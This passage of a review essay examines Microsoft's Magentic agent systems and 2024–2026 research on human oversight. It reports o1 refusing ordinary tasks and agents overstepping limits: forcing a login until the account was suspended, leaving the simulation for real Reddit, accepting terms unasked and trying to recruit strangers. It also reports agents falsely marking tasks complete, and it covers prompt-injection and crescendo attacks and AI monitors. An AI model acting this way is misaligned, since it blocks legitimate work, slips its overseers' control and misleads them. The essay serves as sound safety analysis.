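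The GAIA and AssistantBench figures come from a version that used OpenAI's o1-preview for planning and coding and GPT-4o for the rest. On WebArena the researchers reported only an all-GPT-4o version, because o1 refused 26% of the tasks on a simulated site for managing software projects. One refused task was to create a group with a few named members, so the model was evidently too cautious for some ordinary office work. The agent team also acted far too boldly in the incidents described below.

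WebArena had no hidden test questions, so the researchers set aside 390 tasks and used the other 422 while debugging. Magentic-One completed 35.1% of the development tasks and 30.5% of those set aside. Fourney and colleagues take this as a sign that they had at least mildly tuned the system to the tasks they had seen. They may be right, but a gap of under five points between samples of this size could also be due to chance.

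They also suggest that Magentic-One competes better on hard tasks than on easy ones, because its planning adds overhead that is worthwhile only in long tasks. Their results on AssistantBench fit this, but on GAIA the stronger version beat the best rival on the easiest questions (54.8% against 53.8%) and trailed it on both harder levels.

To measure how much each part of the system contributed, the researchers first replaced the Orchestrator with a simple version that only chose which agent should go next. Performance on GAIA's practice questions fell by 31%. Fourney and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing ledgers, but the simple version also lacked planning, progress checks, loop detection and explicit instructions, so the test cannot show which of these mattered. Removing any one specialist agent lowered performance by 21% to 39%.

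The team was slow and expensive. Most tasks took dozens of calls to a language model, which could add up to several dollars and tens of minutes. The researchers had GPT-4o summarise the logs and label the problems in them. The problem it labelled most often was agents repeating an action that wasn't working, such as a failed search. The second most common was the team marking tasks complete without checking the result. These labels depend on GPT-4o having read the logs correctly, but the lack of checking matters for a system meant to work unsupervised.

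### What went wrong

When the researchers removed specialists, the remaining agents sometimes found other ways to do the missing agents' work. Without Coder and ComputerTerminal, FileSurfer read a program and predicted its output. Without FileSurfer, the other agents looked for a website that could display a PDF. Fourney and colleagues call these solutions creative. In some of the incidents in their section on risks, agents seem to have worked around obstacles in the same way when they should have respected them.

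In the most detailed case, a configuration error kept the agents from logging in to one of WebArena's simulated websites. They kept trying until the site temporarily suspended the account, and then tried to reset its password. The design may have contributed to this, because a stalled team gets a new plan and tries something different, and neither loop includes a step for asking a person what to do.

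In other cases, agents left the simulation. WebArena's tasks call its forum Reddit because the posts come from there, but the site runs on different software, Postmill. Some agents worked out that they were not on Reddit and tried to start the task on the real site, until a network block stopped them. They were following their instructions literally, but the task could have had them posting or voting among real users. The researchers later added a note to the instructions explaining what the site was.

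Agents also quickly accepted cookie agreements and websites' terms and conditions without asking anyone, though they refused captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The researchers were more worried that, in a handful of cases, agents tried to recruit people to help them by posting on social media or emailing textbook authors. One drafted a freedom of information request to a government body. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped them. The behaviour continued until the researchers told the agents not to do it.

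All this happened even though the researchers ran every task in a container, used simulated websites where they could, chose models with safety training and content filters, and watched the logs closely.

The incidents are anecdotes, and the report gives no rates, so "a handful" of attempts to recruit people could mean a handful in a hundred runs or in many thousands. Fourney and colleagues also don't say which of the two versions was involved, or measure how much the instruction against recruiting people helped. The incidents do show that agents built from 2024 models could do such things without anyone prompting them to misbehave.

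Similar behaviour has since occurred outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classes most of its cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The Magentic-One agents' attempt to reset the password also fits that description.

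### What the researchers recommended

Fourney and colleagues conclude that agents need "a strict principle of least privilege, and maximum oversight". Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The incidents support least privilege fairly well, because missing accounts and a blocked network stopped agents from doing harm. They also show its limits, because an agent that needs a browser for its task can use the same browser to accept a contract.

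The researchers' main proposal for oversight is that agents should distinguish between actions that are easy to undo, actions that take some effort to undo, and actions that cannot be undone. The system should pause and ask a person before a step that is hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting files, sending emails or filing forms. Magentic-One had no such pause and the researchers did not test one, so the report has no evidence on how many of the incidents it would have prevented or how often it would have interrupted harmless work. A later system, Magentic-UI, added this kind of pause with its action guard.

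Fourney and colleagues also see a practical reason to involve people. Much of the cost came from stuck agents, and a person who stepped in early might save many rounds of trial and error. The researchers didn't test this either.

Other recommendations concern dangers the researchers expected but had not yet seen. Agents on the open web will meet the same scams and false information as people. Attackers who expect agents to visit can also use prompt injection, planting text in a web page or file to make an AI follow instructions its user did not give. Such an attack could expose any personal information the agent holds about its user. As evidence that agents are easy to fool, the researchers point out that WebSurfer only occasionally noticed that the simulated forum was not Reddit. When it did notice, it sometimes left for the real site.

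To reduce these risks, the researchers suggest tools that check for misspelled imitations of web addresses and for valid security certificates, and training that includes examples of scams to refuse. They also describe a danger specific to conversations with many turns, the "crescendo attack", in which someone starts with a harmless request and gradually escalates until the model agrees to something it would have refused at the outset. Agents that constantly send each other requests could drift the same way, through a malicious agent or by accident. The researchers think filters on the model's inputs and outputs should help for now, but they want developers to train models for long exchanges and have testers deliberately attack the systems to find weaknesses.

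The last risk they discuss is that agents could replace workers or erode their skills. They respond with a design goal that people and agents working together should achieve more than agents alone. This is a weaker standard than complementary performance, which requires the team to outperform the person alone as well. Magentic-One's tests could not have measured whether it met even the weaker standard, because they compared agents with people on two of the benchmarks but never had people and agents work together.

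## Keeping people in control of agents: proposals, tests and objections (2024 to 2026)

Several of Magentic-One's builders soon examined what an agent and its user would have to tell each other for the user to stay in control. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) start from common ground, a term from the psychology of conversation for the knowledge and assumptions that two people share. People build common ground by checking that they understand each other, for example by nodding, repeating an instruction or asking a question. For agents, Bansal and colleagues use the term to mean only a working agreement about the goal, the state of the world and what is likely to happen next, and they don't suggest that an agent understands these things as a person would.

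"Challenges in Human-Agent Communication" lists twelve challenges. Three concern what users must tell agents: what to achieve, which preferences to respect along the way, and what to do differently next time. In one hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to plan a business trip, and it plans a holiday with scenic layovers and a resort far from the meeting.

Five concern what agents must tell users: what they can do, what they are about to do, what they are doing now, what side effects they have caused, and whether they reached the goal. In a real example, the authors asked ChatGPT to chart a public data set about leaves. ChatGPT could browse the web, but the tool in which it ran code had no internet access, so ChatGPT charted simulated data instead. Knowing that ChatGPT could browse would not have helped a user expect this.

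The other four apply in both directions: how users can verify an agent's behaviour, how the agent can avoid seeming inconsistent, how much detail to give, and which past interactions to take into account. In an invented example about detail, an agent runs someone's social media accounts and reports every draft and schedule change. The user gets dozens of notices and misses the one about a post that will now coincide with a sensitive industry event.

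That example shows a conflict within the list. Users need to know what an agent is doing, but each notice or request for permission makes the next one easier to overlook. Bansal and colleagues suggest remedies, such as showing users a plan to approve or summarising side effects afterwards, but do not test them. They drew the list from their experience and reading, and did not count how often each problem occurs.

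### One task in Magentic-UI

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built some of these remedies into a working system. They adapted the Magentic-One team and added the user as a member to whom the Orchestrator can assign steps. Their main example is an employee who needs a seat on the next day's shuttle to work.

The employee types the request. The Orchestrator asks about anything unclear, then drafts a plan in ordinary language, naming the agent for each step. The employee can correct the booking link or the pick-up point by editing the text, and nothing runs until the employee accepts the plan. Plans written as computer programs could have included branches and parallel steps, but many users could not have read them.

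While the agent works, the employee can watch its browser, take over to choose a different seat, and hand control back. The Orchestrator can also ask the employee to solve a captcha, enter payment details or clear up an ambiguity, though it is instructed to try the other agents first. The system asks for approval before completing the booking. In the meantime, the employee can start another task, such as a summary of new research papers, and an indicator shows which task needs attention. Afterwards, the employee can review the agent's actions to check the booking, and save the plan for the next trip.

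The action guard requests approval using labels that developers give to each type of action. Uploading a file is labeled always irreversible and always requires approval, while scrolling is labeled never irreversible and doesn't require it. Clicking a button is labeled "maybe" because a button can open a menu or place an order, so a language model judges whether each click needs approval. Web agents click often, so the protection depends heavily on these judgments, but none of the paper's evaluations measured how often they were wrong.

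Some of the other protections work even if the judge and the user both make mistakes. The agents run in containers, and their browser starts without the user's saved logins.

### Tests with a simulated user, twelve people and 24 attacks

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a person's help improves Magentic-UI's results by having a language model play the person. Working alone, Magentic-UI succeeded on 30.3% of 162 practice questions from GAIA. When the simulated user ran on the same model as the agents but had a human-written plan for each question, success rose to 51.9%, although the agents asked for help in only 10% of tasks. When the user had no extra information but ran on a stronger model, success rose to 42.6%, and the agents asked for help in 4.3% of tasks.

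The researchers see this as a sign that even light human involvement can make agents much more useful. But when the agents produced no answer, the simulated user supplied one, and the better-informed user did so in 18% of tasks. The gain was 21.6 percentage points, so much of it could have come from the user answering the question. The human-written plans also often contained the answer. The researchers told the simulated user not to reveal it, but the user still did so in 6% of the tasks that the agents answered.

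People working alone still do far better on GAIA, so the team did not achieve complementary performance. The case for such a team must be that occasional help takes a person far less time than doing the whole job, but the test did not measure anyone's time. Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in whenever they like. But real users can also be busy with something else or skim the plan, so they could do worse than the results suggest.

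The study with real people was small and mainly tested usability. Twelve people, all somewhat familiar with agents, spent an hour with Magentic-UI and ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a spreadsheet, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Their answers gave a usability score of 74.58 out of 100, but only five of the twelve said they would like to use the system frequently.

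They disagreed about when the system should ask for approval. People wanted it to ask before a payment, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Two preferred too many requests to too few. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no.

Participants also differed in how carefully they checked the results. One reviewed the code and all the screenshots. Another noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." That participant also felt confident leaving tasks to run because the system seemed to have so many safeguards. This was one person in a short study, but the behavior resembles the over-reliance in the CHI experiment and raises the possibility that visible safeguards make people check less.

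For the safety test, the researchers wrote 24 scenarios in which the user asked for something risky, or a website tried to deceive the agent, for instance with a fake browser update, or contained a prompt injection. No attack succeeded against the default protections. When the researchers turned protections off, the deceptive websites still failed but prompt injection worked, so the model alone was not enough to keep the agent safe.

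The system's builders wrote the 24 scenarios, so these were not a random sample of real attacks, and real attackers would adapt to the defences. Even with a random sample, blocking all 24 attacks would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 12%. The defence also relied partly on asking the user before a risky step, which stops an attack only if the user says no. If the user mistakenly said yes, the containers and the empty browser would limit the damage.

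### When agents buy from agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated market in which AI agents act for both buyers and sellers. A person would see much less there than in Magentic-UI, where the user can watch the browser.

In the larger version, 100 buying agents deal with 300 selling agents. Each customer wants one to three items, for example from a Mexican restaurant, and one or two features, such as parking. The buying agent searches for restaurants, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays. A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the usual price of the items, and any other purchase is worth nothing. If the items usually cost $20, a suitable meal at $18 leaves the customer $22 better off, and the same meal at a restaurant without the required parking leaves the customer $18 worse off. The researchers added up these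 amounts and compared the total with the highest the market could have produced.

They varied the language model, the quality of the search, the number of results, the order of listings and offers, and the honesty of the sellers. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Agents did worse with a more realistic search, but the commercial models still did better than simply buying from the cheapest place with the right menu.

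Longer lists of results led to worse choices. Increasing the results from 3 to 100 lowered the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses, however many they saw.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was agents' habit of accepting the first offer. Agents did so between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and usually ignored the third offer. The researchers put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, which would reward sellers for speed instead of price or quality. In their mildest case, GPT-4.1 chose a contractor's first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5, which is below that range. The related test of list order used three identical businesses. If the offers in this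 test were also identical, taking the first one cost the customer nothing, so these percentages show that agents don't compare offers but don't show how much customers lose as a result.

Models differed more in how well they resisted dishonest sellers. These sellers invented awards and reviews, spread fear about competitors or hid a prompt injection in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest seller.

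The experiments used 2025 models buying from invented businesses, and no agent learned from experience. Bansal and colleagues conclude that agents should assist people instead of replacing them, particularly in high-stakes purchases. But no person took part in the experiments, and having people approve payments would not fix every fault the researchers found. Someone who approves a payment may notice that the restaurant has no parking, but won't see a better offer that the agent didn't wait for.

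On his website in April 2026, Bansal wrote that he was building "useful societies of agents". He also presented Magentic-UI as an alternative to autonomy for its own sake, with "full transparency" among its features. But many participants in the Magentic-UI study found long records of the agent's actions overwhelming.

### Can people keep watching?

Asking people to approve every action would make the problem worse. In Magentic-UI's test runs on live websites, events typically came about five seconds apart. At that pace, someone running three tasks at once would have to approve something every 1.7 seconds, or hold up the work and lose the time the agents were supposed to save.

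In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents also wears down the abilities people need to do it. Repeated requests cause approval fatigue, and people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Over a longer period, people who hand over their work lose practice and become worse at spotting mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, when she argued that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

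Careless approvals create a further danger with AI. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train models on them, the models will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make people even less likely to check carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues base their case on earlier research and report no new experiment. Some of that research is only loosely related to overseeing agents, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility but don't show that it has happened.

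*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) offers more direct evidence, though the two papers are not fully independent because Passi worked on both. In mid-2025 the researchers interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it work. To save time when reviewing, they assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading lines that "looked legit".

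Trusting the plan is a particular problem for Magentic-UI because users approve it before they see any work. Mozannar and colleagues report that agents often did more in a step than its description implied. Passing tests can also be misleading. To build the benchmark in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed programs so that they no longer did what their documentation said but still passed every existing test.

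Several developers treated an unusually long run as a warning sign, and some evidence supports this habit. On a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Magentic-UI's median time was 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most gave their agents small tasks, so skipping live monitoring may have been sensible, and at least one read every line of code for serious projects. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary because the agents produce more than anyone can review. Interviews cannot show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through.

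Mitchell and colleagues want to repair human oversight. They suggest that people record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, review related actions in batches, take breaks and regularly do the work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. The authors admit that users may dislike the extra effort and that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

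They also answer three objections. People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but agents take actions rather than just returning something to read. Better explanations may help, but reading them takes attention that people are already running short of. Developers may hope to make oversight unnecessary by training models on human feedback, but that feedback has to come from people who are still paying attention.

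AI could help direct that attention. Sun and colleagues tested AI monitors that search an agent's work for decisions a person should check, such as deleting data the user wanted to keep. Across eight models, grouping the evidence by what the agent had done improved the results in most settings. But on 100 real coding sessions, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures. The researchers illustrated the benefit for human oversight with five cases, which is too few to show that people make better decisions with such a monitor.

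Mozannar and colleagues had already partly answered the 2026 critics in the design of Magentic-UI. They aimed to interrupt users as little as possible and to match approvals to the risk of the action. They also believe that people should stay involved even when agents become more reliable, to preserve human agency, settle unforeseen ambiguities and help agents adapt to a changing world.

Interrupting users less often reduces fatigue but leaves them less aware of what the agent has been doing when a request arrives. Mozannar and colleagues had no measure of the right moment to interrupt, so they chose their rule by trying the system out. They suggest that agents might ask for fewer approvals as users come to trust them. But a user who approves everything may have good reason to trust the agent or may have stopped reading, and the record of approvals looks the same either way. Planting errors,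 as Mitchell and colleagues propose, would help distinguish the two cases.
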